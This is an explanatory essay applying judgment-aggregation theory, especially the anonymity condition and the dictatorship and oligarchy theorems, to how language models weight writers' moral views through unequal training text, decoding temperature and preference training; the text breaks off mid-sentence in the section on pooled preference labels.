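# Unequal weight in training text and the anonymity condition on moral judgment aggregation

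## Combining moral judgments, and what it means to treat people alike

Judgment aggregation is a branch of social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures. It examines how a group such as a court, a cabinet or an expert panel can combine its members' yes-or-no views on several connected propositions into one set of views. Anonymity is one of the basic conditions that theorists place on procedures for doing this. It requires that the result not depend on who holds which judgment. Language models are a new setting for this condition. Developers build them from very large collections of text in which some people have stated their moral views thousands of times and most people never have, and the finished model answers moral questions from anyone who asks.

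Suppose Anna keeps an English-language blog with two thousand posts, many of them arguing that there is nothing wrong with gambling. Bala lives in Kano, speaks Hausa, has published nothing, and thinks gambling is wrong. Somebody asks a language model whether gambling is wrong. If the developer trained the model on web text, Anna's posts were probably included and may have changed the answer very slightly. Bala's judgment can have affected the answer only to the extent that other people who share it have written it down.

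Anna and Bala are invented, but their disagreement is common. In the 25-country survey behind Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), 29% of Americans called gambling morally unacceptable, compared with more than 40% of adults in most of the other countries. According to Christian Today's *In many countries, people see others as morally good*, an account of the same survey, 55% of Nigerians called divorce unacceptable, and only one other country had a majority with that view.

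The imbalance in text is also real. Hausa has about 58 million speakers in Nigeria, Niger and neighbouring countries, according to *When Does Data Augmentation Help?* (2026). Yet on 15 August the web-statistics service W3Techs found it on less than 0.1% of the websites whose language it could identify (*Usage of Hausa as content language broken down by top level domains*, 2026). The figure for English that day was 49.5%, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). The number of websites is only a rough measure of the amount of text. Models write Hausa better than they write most African languages, probably because more of it is online.

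### Profiles and rules

Whether the model treats Anna and Bala alike depends on what "alike" means, and judgment aggregation has an exact answer. The model set out by the philosopher Christian List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, starts with a finite set of people, numbered 1 to n, and an agenda, which is the set of propositions they have to judge. For the gambling dispute the agenda might hold these propositions, together with their negations:

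- p: Gambling is morally wrong.
- If p then q: If gambling is morally wrong, the state should ban it.
- q: The state should ban gambling.

The propositions constrain one another, since anybody who accepts p and "if p then q" has to accept q. A person's judgment set, written J, contains the propositions on the agenda that the person accepts. It is complete if it contains either the proposition or its negation for every proposition on the agenda, and consistent if all its members can be true together. A person either accepts a proposition or does not, and List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explicitly leave out degrees of confidence. List and Puppe (2007), in *Judgment aggregation*, apply the theory to normative propositions as well as factual ones. They note that people may agree to disagree about normative propositions, so statistical methods for pooling information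 cannot simply settle these disagreements.

A profile is a list of judgment sets, one for each person. Let Carmen join the other two. Anna rejects p, accepts "if p then q", and rejects q. Bala accepts all three. Carmen thinks gambling wrong but does not think the state should ban it on that account, so she accepts p and rejects the other two. Those three judgment sets, in that order, make up one profile. (A majority accepts p and "if p then q" and yet rejects q, which is the kind of trouble from which the impossibility theorems of the field begin.)

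A judgment aggregation rule is a function F that takes each profile to a single collective judgment set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* stresses that such a rule is only a mapping from inputs to outputs, not a set of instructions, so two procedures that always produce the same outputs from the same inputs are the same rule. The theory can apply to language models only because rules are defined this way. No developer writes down a voting procedure for moral questions, but if people's judgments go in and an answer comes out, one can still ask which mapping connects them. The function also presupposes a fixed set of people, so calling a rule anonymous or not means little until someone specifies whether the electorate consists of texts, writers or everyone affected.

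### The anonymity condition

Let σ be a permutation, that is, any reshuffling of the people 1 to n. A rule F is anonymous if, for every profile it covers and every σ,

F(J₁, J₂, …, Jₙ) = F(Jσ(1), Jσ(2), …, Jσ(n)).

The right-hand side has the same judgment sets, but different people hold them. List and Pettit informally describe the condition as equal weight for all individuals.

Anna rejects proposition p while Bala and Carmen accept it, so under majority voting the group accepts p by two to one. If Anna and Bala exchange judgments, Anna accepts p and Bala rejects it, but the result is still two to one for p. Majority voting depends only on the count, which stays the same however the judgments are reassigned among the three people. A rule that always follows Anna gives "not p" before the exchange and p after it, and one such pair of profiles is enough to violate the anonymity condition.

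Anonymity compares profiles, so a single result can't show whether a rule is anonymous. Anna lost the vote above, and she could lose every vote under an anonymous rule if most people disagree with her. The rule violates anonymity if swapping her views with someone else's would have changed the outcome.

Anonymity also doesn't ensure that a rule is good. List and Puppe describe a parity rule, which accepts a proposition if an odd number of people accept it. This rule is anonymous but absurd, and so is a rule that returns the same judgment set whatever anybody thinks. A company that wrote its model's moral answers in advance and ignored all human judgments would therefore satisfy anonymity among the people it ignored. If the employee who chose the answers is counted as one of the people, however, the rule becomes a dictatorship. In 1952, Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only rule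 for two options that meets four fairness conditions, and anonymity is only one of them.

### Dictatorship, oligarchy and weighted majority

A dictatorship returns the same person's judgment set for every profile: F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = Jᵢ, where i is fixed. That person need not have seized power or even know they are the dictator.

An oligarchy has a fixed, non-empty group M and accepts a proposition exactly when every member of M accepts it. In List's formulation, the collective judgment set is the intersection of the oligarchs' judgment sets. If one oligarch accepts p and another rejects it, the group has no judgment on p, because neither p nor its negation is in the intersection. Each oligarch therefore has a veto, and people outside M have no influence. A dictatorship is an oligarchy in which M has one member. If M contains everyone, the oligarchy is the unanimity rule, which is anonymous, so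 an oligarchy violates anonymity only if M leaves someone out.

List and Puppe also discuss oligarchies with a default, in which a position fixed beforehand prevails when the oligarchs disagree. This variant is relevant to language models, which usually give an answer. "Oligarchy" without qualification means the version that yields no judgment when the oligarchs disagree.

In a weighted majority rule each person i has a number wᵢ as voting weight. Write vᵢ = 1 if person i accepts the proposition and vᵢ = −1 if person i rejects it. The group accepts the proposition when

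w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ > 0,

rejects it when the sum is below zero, and ties at zero. With equal weights this is simple majority.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists majorities with unequal weights among the violations of anonymity. This is generally true, but some unequal weights give the same results as simple majority, which is anonymous. If Anna has a weight of 3 and Bala and Carmen have 2 each, any two of them still outvote the third, just as under simple majority. If Anna's weight is raised to 5, she outvotes the other two together, which makes her a dictator. When ties cannot occur, every weighted majority among three people is either simple majority or a dictatorship, and other kinds require a larger group.

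So suppose Dana and Emre join, and Anna has a weight of 3 while the other four have a weight of 1 each. The table shows the result for p under four rules in three profiles. The second profile is the first with Anna's and Bala's judgments swapped, so an anonymous rule must give the same result in both.

| Rule | Only Anna and Carmen accept p | Only Bala and Carmen accept p | Everyone but Anna accepts p | Anonymous? | Oligarchy? |
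|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | p rejected | p rejected | p accepted | Yes | No |
| Dictatorship of Anna | p accepted | p rejected | p rejected | No | Only as the one-member limiting case |
| Oligarchy of Anna and Carmen | p accepted | No judgment | No judgment | No | Yes |
| Weighted majority (Anna 3, others 1) | p accepted | p rejected | p accepted | No | No |

The last three rules all fail the exchange test, but the third profile separates the weighted majority from the other two. Under the weighted majority, Anna holds three sevenths of the total weight and needs only one ally to win. She has no veto, though, because the other four can defeat her if they all vote against her. No number of outsiders can defeat a dictator or an oligarch.

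List and Puppe treat non-dictatorship and anonymity as two separate democratic requirements. An anonymous rule for two or more people cannot have a dictator, but a rule without a dictator can still be very far from anonymous. Showing that no single person controls a model's moral answers would therefore establish little about whether the model treats people alike.

### How developers make a language model

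*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model is made in stages. Developers first gather text from across the internet, filter out harmful and duplicate material, and try to improve the representation of different topics and sources. In the next stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict this text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections in the network to reduce its errors. (Engineers call those strengths "weights", but here the word always means a share of influence.) After weeks or months and up to trillions of examples, this produces a base model. At this stage a writer's or a language's weight is first of all its share of the tokens, and developers can change that share. *AfriqueLLM* (2026), which gave existing models further training in African languages, had about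 500 million tokens of Hausa. It capped English at roughly a billion tokens and repeated the Hausa text up to three times, so that each language supplied about 1.07 billion.

Post-training makes the base model usable. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others, based either on whether a checker can verify the answer, as in mathematics and code, or on which outputs human raters prefer. Human ratings are more likely than verified answers to carry moral judgments. Developers usually fit a scoring function to the raters' choices and then train the model to score well on it. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) observes that this method compresses human preferences into a single number and treats the raters as interchangeable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social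 Choice* (2026) describes the method as an implicit act of social choice. A finished model's moral answer can therefore reflect the people who wrote the pretraining text, the people who rated outputs, or the developers who selected both.

### Three questions to keep apart

Training of this kind is identity-blind, since it runs on pooled text or labels and treats the raters as interchangeable. It can still violate anonymity, because the exchange test concerns people and their judgments. If Anna and Bala had held each other's views, Anna's many posts on gambling would have argued against it, and Bala, now tolerant of it, would still have published nothing. The training text would have been different even though the same two judgments existed. Strictly, this violates anonymity only if some exchange of this sort changes the model's answer and the electorate includes people like Bala. Someone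 who takes the electorate to be the texts themselves may reach the opposite verdict about the same model.

Violating anonymity would not by itself make the model an oligarchy in the strict sense, which requires a fixed group whose members each hold a veto, whose agreement always suffices, and outside which nobody counts. Critics of the dominance of English online might fairly use the word in its ordinary sense, but producing a large share of the training tokens does not give a group that kind of control. Relevant evidence would show what a model does when its most heavily represented writers disagree, and whether people with little weight, taken together, ever prevail against them.

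Neither of those verdicts settles the practical question of whether reweighting can correct an unequal weighting. Reweighting means changing how much each text, label or person counts in training so that the totals match a chosen population. The correction may be easy, or the judgments it requires may be missing from the data. Bala's case is awkward because counting every Hausa page ten times will amplify the Hausa speakers who publish, and they may or may not agree with him about gambling.

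## What the theorems say about giving up anonymity

Anonymity, the equal treatment of a group's members, is one of a small set of conditions that each look reasonable but that no judgment aggregation rule can satisfy together. A group that wants consistent collective judgments must therefore give up another condition, such as anonymity. Dropping only anonymity leaves very little except dictatorships and oligarchies. A language model trained on very unequal text doesn't have to be either, because a rule can weight people unequally and still produce inconsistent judgments.

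### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose three people judge these propositions:

- p: Animals feel pain.
- q: If animals feel pain, hurting them is wrong.
- r: Hurting animals is wrong.

Here q is the conditional and r is the conclusion, whereas in the gambling example q was the conclusion. The "if" in q is used as in elementary logic, so q is false only when p is true and r is false. Anyone who denies that animals feel pain therefore counts as accepting q.

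Person 1 accepts all three. Person 2 thinks that animals feel pain but that this doesn't make it wrong to hurt them, so accepts only p. Person 3 denies that animals feel pain and sees no other reason against hurting them, so accepts only q.

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Person 2 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Person 3 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
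| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Although each person's judgments are consistent, the majority's are not: it holds that animals feel pain, that hurting them is wrong if they do, and that hurting them is not wrong. A 1986 article by Kornhauser and Sager drew attention to the problem in law. It discussed a court whose majority votes on the issues in a contract case conflicted with its majority vote on liability. The philosopher Philip Pettit later generalised the problem as the discursive dilemma.

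The clash arises because the majorities are made up of different people. Persons 1 and 2 form the majority for p, persons 1 and 3 form the majority for q, and only person 1 belongs to both. According to List, majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments whenever the agenda contains a minimally inconsistent set of three or more propositions, meaning an inconsistent set that becomes consistent if one removes any of its members. Here that set is p, q and "not r". Majority voting avoids this problem if no minimally inconsistent set on the agenda has more than two propositions.

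### Four conditions that no rule meets

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. In List's later formulation, the theorem has four conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile of complete and consistent judgment sets.
- Collective rationality: the result is always complete and consistent.
- Anonymity: the result stays the same when people exchange judgments.
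- Systematicity: the collective judgment on a proposition depends only on which people accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

If the agenda contains two logically simple propositions and either their conjunction, their disjunction or a conditional linking them, no rule satisfies all four conditions. The animal agenda qualifies, since q is a conditional linking p and r.

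Universal domain excludes rules that work only for groups whose members happen to agree in convenient ways. Collective rationality matters because inconsistent judgments cannot guide action, and because a group often has to settle every question before it. A committee may insist on this condition, but a language model is not guaranteed to meet it, so the consistency of models' moral judgments has to be tested.

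Systematicity is the most disputed of the four, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. It combines independence, which forbids the group to use people's views on p when it decides r, with neutrality, which forbids the group to apply a stricter standard to one proposition than to another. The main argument for independence is that without it people can sometimes get the collective judgment they want on one proposition by misreporting their view on another.

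The animal example shows why the conditions conflict. Under systematicity, the verdict on a proposition depends only on who accepts it. Under anonymity, only the number of those people matters, so two propositions with equally many supporters must get the same verdict. In the example, p, q and "not r" have two supporters each, so the rule must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the rule accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "not p", "not q" and r. But "not q" means that animals feel pain and hurting them is not wrong, which contradicts both "not p" and r.

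This argument does not assume majority rule, so it also applies to rules that require two thirds or that favour minorities. It extends to larger groups in the same way as List and Pettit's own proof. For an odd number above three, one adds people in pairs. One member of each pair judges as person 2 does, and the other denies that animals feel pain but thinks hurting them is wrong for a different reason. Each pair adds one supporter each for p, q and "not r", so the three still have equal support. In a group of even size, half can accept p while the other half reject it, so p and "not p" have equal support.

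A group can avoid this problem while keeping anonymity. One way is to take the propositions in a fixed order and follow the majority on each unless that would contradict an earlier judgment. If the three people start with p and q, they also accept r, which is person 1's position. If they start with r and then p, they reach person 2's position, and if they start with r and then q, they reach person 3's. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose which of these positions the group adopts. Another way is to accept only propositions that more than two thirds of the group accept. This guarantees consistency on the animal agenda, but here the group would accept nothing, because at most two of the three people accept any proposition or negation.

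Majority judgments can also be consistent if the group's members can stand in a line so that, for each proposition, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The majority judgments then match those of the person in the middle. The three people in the example can't line up like this, because each of them is alone against the other two on one proposition and would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. List regards giving up independence as the most compelling of the escape routes. Wanting consistency does not by itself require treating people unequally.

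### Rules without anonymity

List and Pettit call giving up anonymity the authority strategy. A group names one person, or perhaps a few, whose judgments stand for the whole. List and Pettit think companies do something like this when they leave the directors to keep the company's positions coherent, though the shareholders may revolt. A milder version gives the authority power only when the members' votes produce a contradiction, but it violates systematicity as well as anonymity.

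If systematicity stays, giving up anonymity allows only dictatorships. List reports this as a 2006 theorem by Pauly and van Hees, which holds for the same agendas and also assumes universal domain and collective rationality. The animal example can show why no milder rule works.

Call a set of people a winning coalition if the group accepts a proposition whenever exactly those people accept it. Under systematicity, the same coalitions win for every proposition. Assume that the group accepts whatever everyone accepts, and that a winning coalition still wins when more people join it. (For this agenda the second assumption follows from the other conditions.) Let C and D be any two winning coalitions, and hand out the judgments as follows:

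- People in both C and D judge as person 1 does.
- People in C but not in D judge as person 2 does.
- People outside C judge as person 3 does.

Exactly the members of C accept p, so the group accepts p. Every member of D accepts q, perhaps along with some others, so the group accepts q. The group must then accept r, which follows from p and q. The people who accept r are exactly those in both C and D, so the overlap of C and D must also be a winning coalition.

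Repeating this step leads to a smallest winning coalition, which every other winning coalition contains. It has at least one member, since otherwise the group would accept propositions that everybody rejects. Suppose it has two or more, and Anna is one of them. Then neither Anna alone nor everybody except Anna is a winning coalition. If Anna accepts a proposition that all the others reject, the group accepts neither the proposition nor its negation. This violates collective rationality, which requires a complete result, so the smallest winning coalition has exactly one member, who is a dictator.

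Completeness is needed only in the last step. Without it, the smallest winning coalition can have any number of members, and the group accepts a proposition exactly when all of them do. Such a rule is called an oligarchy. Dietrich and List (2006) proved this in general in *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*. They required only that the collective judgments be deductively closed, meaning that the group accepts any proposition on the agenda that follows from those it already accepts. The group may leave any number of questions open. They were responding to the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who had blamed the impossibility results on completeness, calling it a "strong and unnatural assumption". Dropping it helps very little, because only oligarchies satisfy the remaining conditions, and restoring anonymity leaves only the unanimity rule. In the animal example, the unanimity rule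 yields no judgment on anything.

### The agendas to which this applies

These results hold only when the propositions on the agenda are connected closely enough. An agenda is non-simple if it has a minimally inconsistent set of at least three members. It is even-number-negatable if negating an even number of members in one of its minimally inconsistent sets makes that set consistent. It is path-connected ("totally blocked" in some papers) if a chain of conditional entailments leads from each proposition to every other. For example, p conditionally entails r because p and q together entail r.

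The table lists the rules that satisfy each combination of requirements. All four rows assume universal domain and unanimity preservation. Unanimity preservation means that the group adopts any judgment set that everyone holds.

| Collective judgments must be | Further condition | The agenda is even-number-negatable and | Rules that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and consistent | Systematicity | non-simple | Dictatorships |
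| Complete and consistent | Independence | path-connected | Dictatorships |
| Deductively closed | Systematicity | non-simple | Oligarchies, including dictatorships |
| Deductively closed | Independence | path-connected | Oligarchies, including dictatorships |

For groups of three or more, if an agenda fails any one of the agenda conditions, some other rule satisfies the requirements. Rankings of three or more options form an agenda that meets all the conditions, and for them the second row is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about preferences.

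The animal agenda is non-simple. It is also even-number-negatable, because negating p and "not r" turns the inconsistent set into "not p", q and r, which a person can consistently believe. It is not path-connected, because chains that start from "not p" reach q and r but never lead to p. The rows with systematicity therefore apply to it, but those with independence alone do not.

Dietrich and List (2013) showed in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that, for an agenda of this form, the complete and consistent rules that satisfy independence and preserve unanimity are all oligarchies with a default position for cases of disagreement. One of them makes everybody an oligarch and is therefore anonymous. It accepts p only if everyone does, and accepts each of q and r if at least one person does. Applied to the three people, it rejects p and accepts q and r. The group would hold that animals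 feel no pain and that hurting them is wrong, a combination that none of its members believes. The List–Pettit theorem does not apply to this rule because the rule sets a different threshold for p than for q and r.

This last result depends on reading "if" as elementary logic does. Many people who deny that animals feel pain would not think that this alone commits them to q, and Dietrich and List find that rules other than oligarchies become possible on stricter readings of the conditional. The results that use systematicity are more robust. *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List 2005) replaces systematicity with a weaker condition, unbiasedness, which requires only that a rule treat each proposition and its negation alike. Its theorem covers conditional logics as well as elementary logic. No anonymous rule satisfies unbiasedness, universal domain and collective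 rationality on an agenda like this one. Without anonymity, the collective judgment always depends on a single person, although the rule may reverse that person's judgments.

### The same dispute with weights

Weighted majority voting treats each proposition and its negation alike (ties aside), so these theorems apply to it. Unless one person decides everything, it produces inconsistent judgments in some profile. The next table shows, for the same three people, the weight in favour of each proposition.

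| Rule | p | q | r | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | accepted (0.7) | accepted (0.7) | rejected (0.4) | No |
| Weights 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | accepted (0.98) | accepted (0.51) | rejected (0.49) | No |
| Weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | accepted (0.8) | accepted (0.8) | accepted (0.6) | Yes |
| Oligarchy of persons 1 and 2 | accepted | open | open | Yes |

Weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give the same results as simple majority, just as 3, 2 and 2 did in the gambling example, so the dilemma is unchanged. The same is true of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, even though person 3 has about a twenty-fifth as much weight as each of the others.

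With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the contradiction disappears. Only person 1 accepts r, but person 1 outweighs persons 2 and 3 combined, so the group accepts r whatever the other two think. The group is consistent because it adopts all of person 1's judgments, which are consistent.

The oligarchy in the last row accepts p, on which persons 1 and 2 agree, and has no judgment on q or r, on which they differ. Weighted majority voting can give the same results only if persons 1 and 2 each have exactly half the weight, person 3 has none, and ties leave a question open. Moving one hundredth of the weight from each of them to person 3 gives the second row, where nobody has a veto. No set of weights can reproduce an oligarchy of three or more. Any two oligarchs who accept a proposition would have to tie with a third who rejects it, which is possible only if all three have zero weight.

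The first two weighted rules in the table are equivalent to simple majority, so they do not show what happens when unequal weights violate anonymity without creating a dictator. The earlier group of five does. Anna has a weight of 3, and Bala, Carmen, Dana and Emre have 1 each. Suppose Anna judges as person 1 does, Bala as person 2, and the other three as person 3. By head count the group rejects p by three to two, accepts q by four to one and rejects r by four to one, which is consistent. By weight it accepts p by four to three, accepts q by six to one and rejects r by four to three, so the unequal weights create a contradiction.

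When no tie is possible, weighted majority voting on the animal agenda is consistent in every profile only if one person holds more than half the weight. Suppose nobody does, and add up people's weights in any order until the total passes one half. The person whose weight takes it past one half forms one group, the people counted earlier form a second, and the people not yet counted form a third. Each group has less than half the weight, so any two together have more than half. If the three groups judge as persons 1, 2 and 3 do, the dilemma returns.

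The threshold of one half applies only to voting on each proposition separately. List also describes distance-based rules, which choose the consistent judgment set that disagrees least, in total, with the individual sets. In the animal example, each person differs from each of the others on two propositions, so with equal weights their three positions tie for first place. With weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, person 1's position wins outright. A small advantage in weight therefore settles every question in this profile, although persons 2 and 3 would still prevail if they agreed with each other.

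### Blocs and divided groups

The 0.6 weight in the table could be shared by many people. If a bloc of people who give the same answers on the propositions in question holds more than half the weight, every proposition they accept has more than half the weight behind it, and every proposition they reject has less. Weighted majority voting then returns the bloc's judgment set whatever anyone else thinks, so the bloc rules as a dictator would. A thousand such people with 0.0006 of the weight each have the same effect as one person with 0.6, even if they don't coordinate or know of one another.

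A bloc has power only while its members agree. A dictator who changes their mind still decides the group's judgment, but if some members of a bloc change their minds, the rest may be in the minority. The members must also agree on all the connected propositions. Suppose people with 0.6 of the weight all think that hurting animals is wrong, some because animals feel pain and others for religious reasons. The group will accept r, and it will also accept q, because on the elementary reading of "if" everybody who accepts r accepts q. But its judgment on p may depend on the people with the remaining 0.4.

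A large group may decide nothing if it is divided on every proposition. Suppose that people who write in one language have 0.6 of the total weight. Within that group, those who agree with person 1 have 0.24, those who agree with person 2 have 0.18, and those who agree with person 3 have 0.18. The outsiders have the other 0.4 and agree with each other on p, q and r. They need slightly more than 0.1 from the larger group to win any vote, and the larger group has at least 0.18 on each side of every proposition. So the outsiders get their way on all three, whichever consistent position they take. If the outsiders were divided in the same proportions as the larger group, the three positions would have 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 of the total weight, and the collective judgments would be inconsistent again.

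## Training described as a weighted vote

Pretraining combines what many people wrote, although nobody adopted a weighted voting rule for language models' moral answers. In an idealised model, each prediction is a weighted average of the writers' own answers, and one can calculate how much each writer contributes to it. This average gives probabilities rather than a judgment, so whether the model treats people alike also depends on how it turns those probabilities into an answer.

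### What the best predictor predicts

Suppose the words "Gambling is" occur a thousand times in the training text. The next word is "fine" in 600 places and "wrong" in the other 400. During pretraining the model incurs a penalty for every word, and the penalty is larger the less probable the model had made that word. If it gives "fine" the probability h, the penalties add up to

−600 log h − 400 log(1 − h).

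This total is smallest when 600/h = 400/(1 − h), so h = 0.6. The best prediction for each word is the frequency with which it comes next in the pooled text. The same result holds for any number of possible continuations. Engineers call this penalty cross-entropy.

To find out whose 60% this is, divide the text by writer. Let sᵢ be writer i's share of all the text, pᵢ(x) the frequency of the context x in that writer's text, and fᵢ(y | x) the probability that the writer continues x with y. The best predictor gives y the probability

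g₁(x) f₁(y | x) + … + gₖ(x) fₖ(y | x),

where gᵢ(x) = sᵢ pᵢ(x) / (s₁ p₁(x) + … + sₖ pₖ(x)).

The number gᵢ(x) is writer i's weight in context x, the fraction of all occurrences of x that come from that writer.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) derives this average for k writers who all meet the same contexts equally often, so each has a weight of 1/k. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lets writers differ in their subjects, which gives a lawyer more weight in legal contexts than elsewhere, but it still assumes that everybody writes the same amount. Using actual text shares instead, as above, changes nothing else in the derivation.

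A person's weight therefore depends on how much they write about the subject at hand. Suppose Anna publishes nine times as many words as Carmen, but Carmen writes about hurting animals nine times as often per page. For the context "Hurting animals is", Anna's term is 0.9 × 1 and Carmen's is 0.1 × 9, so each has half the weight. On a subject that both mention equally often per page, Anna has nine times Carmen's weight.

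The derivation assumes unlimited text and a model flexible enough to fit it perfectly. Real models come closest to meeting these assumptions in contexts that occur often, while in rare contexts they have to extrapolate from other text.

### Texts, writers and everyone affected

*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) applies the exchange test to rules that return probabilities, which must stay the same after the exchange.

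Suppose first that the voters are texts, so that each occurrence of "Gambling is" is one voter and the word that follows is its vote. If two occurrences swap their next words, the count is still 600 to 400, and the best prediction still gives the more common word a probability of 0.6. Anonymity holds because training doesn't depend on who wrote a text, unless the context includes a byline or another clue to the writer. Developers break anonymity if they repeat only some documents during training.

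The probabilities may not be anonymous if the voters are writers instead. Suppose Anna wrote all 600 occurrences that end in "fine", and Carmen wrote 300 and Dana 100 of those that end in "wrong". If Anna and Dana swap judgments but write as much as before, only 100 occurrences end in "fine", and its probability falls from 0.6 to 0.1. When one writer always gives an answer and another never does, swapping their judgments changes that answer's probability by the difference between their weights. The probabilities are therefore anonymous over writers only if all writers have the same weight in that context.

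This test keeps each person's volume fixed, which is not always realistic, since people often write about a subject because of their view of it. Suppose Anna and Dana would each write 600 times if they favoured gambling but only 100 times if they opposed it. If they swapped judgments, they would also swap volumes, and the prediction would stay the same. Training would then be anonymous between the two of them but biased towards one answer. Differences in volume probably come from both the opinion and the person. Literacy, free time and internet access do not change with a person's opinion, so some failure of anonymity remains.

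The electorate is larger still if it includes everyone the model's answers affect. One of them is Bala, who has published nothing and has zero weight. If Bala and Anna swap judgments, the probability of "fine" falls from 0.6 to zero. Small weights can add up, as when four people with one vote each defeated Anna's three votes. But any number of zero weights still adds up to zero, so if everyone who has never published changed their minds about gambling, the best prediction would stay the same.

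An oligarchy excludes outsiders in the same way, but no writer here has an oligarch's veto, because a view that only Dana holds keeps its 10% no matter what Anna and Carmen write.

### A lottery among writers

Suppose the model picks its next word at random, in proportion to the predicted probabilities. Its answers then appear as often as they would if we drew a writer at random, with chances equal to the weights, and used what that person would have written. Social choice theorists call this a random dictatorship, a rule that follows the judgment of one person drawn with fixed chances. For the model, the chances are fixed only within a given context.

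The lottery need not give everyone an equal chance, but it is anonymous if it does. Suppose Anna, Bala and Carmen each have a one-in-three chance of being picked, and only Anna accepts that gambling is fine. That answer then has a probability of one third, and still does if Anna and Bala exchange judgments. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, note that the uniform lottery is the only random dictatorship that treats everyone equally.

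Each person has an equal chance of being drawn, but only one person's judgment determines the answer. If Anna is drawn, the answer is hers alone, and it would have been different if she and Bala had swapped judgments beforehand. Somebody who asks a model one question gets one draw, so equal chances show up as equal shares of the answers only over many questions or many users.

According to Allan Gibbard's 1977 theorem, as Lederer explains it, the uniform lottery is the only rule that is anonymous, adopts any option that everybody puts first, and never rewards people for misreporting their preferences. It is also very indecisive, because it leaves the outcome to chance as soon as two people disagree. The winner may be an option that everyone but one person ranks last.

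A lottery can avoid the contradictions of majority voting if one draw settles the whole agenda, because the group then adopts one person's consistent judgments. Separate draws for each proposition can still produce contradictions. In the example about animals and pain, if each person is equally likely to be drawn, three independent draws for p, q and r have a 13/27 chance, or almost half, of producing an inconsistent set.

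An idealised model does both, depending on how one asks. Within a single conversation the earlier answers become part of the context, and weight shifts to the writers who would have given them. If the model has accepted p, only persons 1 and 2 still count. If it then accepts q, only person 1 is left, and person 1 accepts r. Three separate conversations amount to three separate draws. (This assumes that the writers' own texts take up the three propositions together.)

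### Sampling and the likeliest answer

Developers and users don't have to sample in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T approaches zero the probability of the most likely option approaches one. Always choosing the most likely next word is called *greedy decoding*.

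For example, three groups might each agree internally on what the state should do about gambling. Group A would leave it alone, group B would license it and group C would ban it.

| Group | Share of people | Share of text | Share of answers at T = 1 | Share of answers at T = 0.5 | Likeliest answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leave it alone | 20% | 60% | 60% | 78% | 100% |
| B: license it | 50% | 30% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
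| C: ban it | 30% | 10% | 10% | 2% | 0% |

Sampling at temperature T = 1 reproduces each group's share of the text, including any imbalance. *On Next-Token Prediction in LLMs* (2025) proves that sampling at T = 1 is faithful to every distribution, whereas other temperatures are faithful only if the options are equally likely or one of them is certain. A model that always gives the most likely answer gives group A's answer to every question, although A is a fifth of the population. This includes yes-or-no questions on which B and C agree with each other against A, because A votes as a bloc and has more than half the weight.

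Wording can distort the result further. Suppose that after "Gambling is", the word "wrong" has a probability of 0.4, "fine" 0.35 and "harmless" 0.25. Greedy decoding, which selects the most probable next word, gives "wrong", although writers with 60% of the weight are tolerant of gambling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the method myopic because it does not take the whole text into account.

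Still, there are good reasons to prefer likelier answers. Zhang and colleagues trained small models on chess games between players rated up to a fixed limit. With a limit of 1000 and a temperature close to zero, the model played at a rating of about 1500. The players made different mistakes, and picking the likeliest move worked like a majority vote that filtered them out. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers attribute such failures to a lack of diversity in the data.

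Abreu and colleagues found something similar with invented facts. They trained a model on text from 100 simulated experts, each of whom had only a fifth of the facts right. The model got more than 80% of the facts right with greedy decoding, but was only about as accurate as a single expert when sampled at T = 1.

In chess and factual questions, mostly errors disappear. On gambling, the minority's judgment disappears too, and people disagree about whether that judgment is an error.

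Deployed models behave much more like the last column of the table than like the column for T = 1. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models 2,262 situations in which a user has to choose between two courses of action, and asked ten people about each situation. They told the models to commit to a choice and took 20 answers per situation at T = 1. Where the ten people split evenly, a model's answers still agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families agreed at least 83% of the time. The situations concern empathy, emotional control, assertiveness and impulsiveness, so not all of them are moral questions, and the experiment can't show whether the option the models favour was the most common one in their training text. It does show that sampling at T = 1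 doesn't guarantee varied answers, which points to the later stages of training as a likely cause.

### Preference training on pooled labels

In post-training, raters compare pairs of responses, and developers pool the resulting labels. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that this process, too, can amount to selecting people at random.

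In their model each response has a list of numerical features, and a person's satisfaction with a response is a weighted sum of these features. A query z is a choice between two responses. Let αᶻ be the difference between the two lists of features, μᶻ the share of labels that favour the first response, and mᶻ the trained model's probability of choosing it. Training on the pooled labels stops improving the fit when

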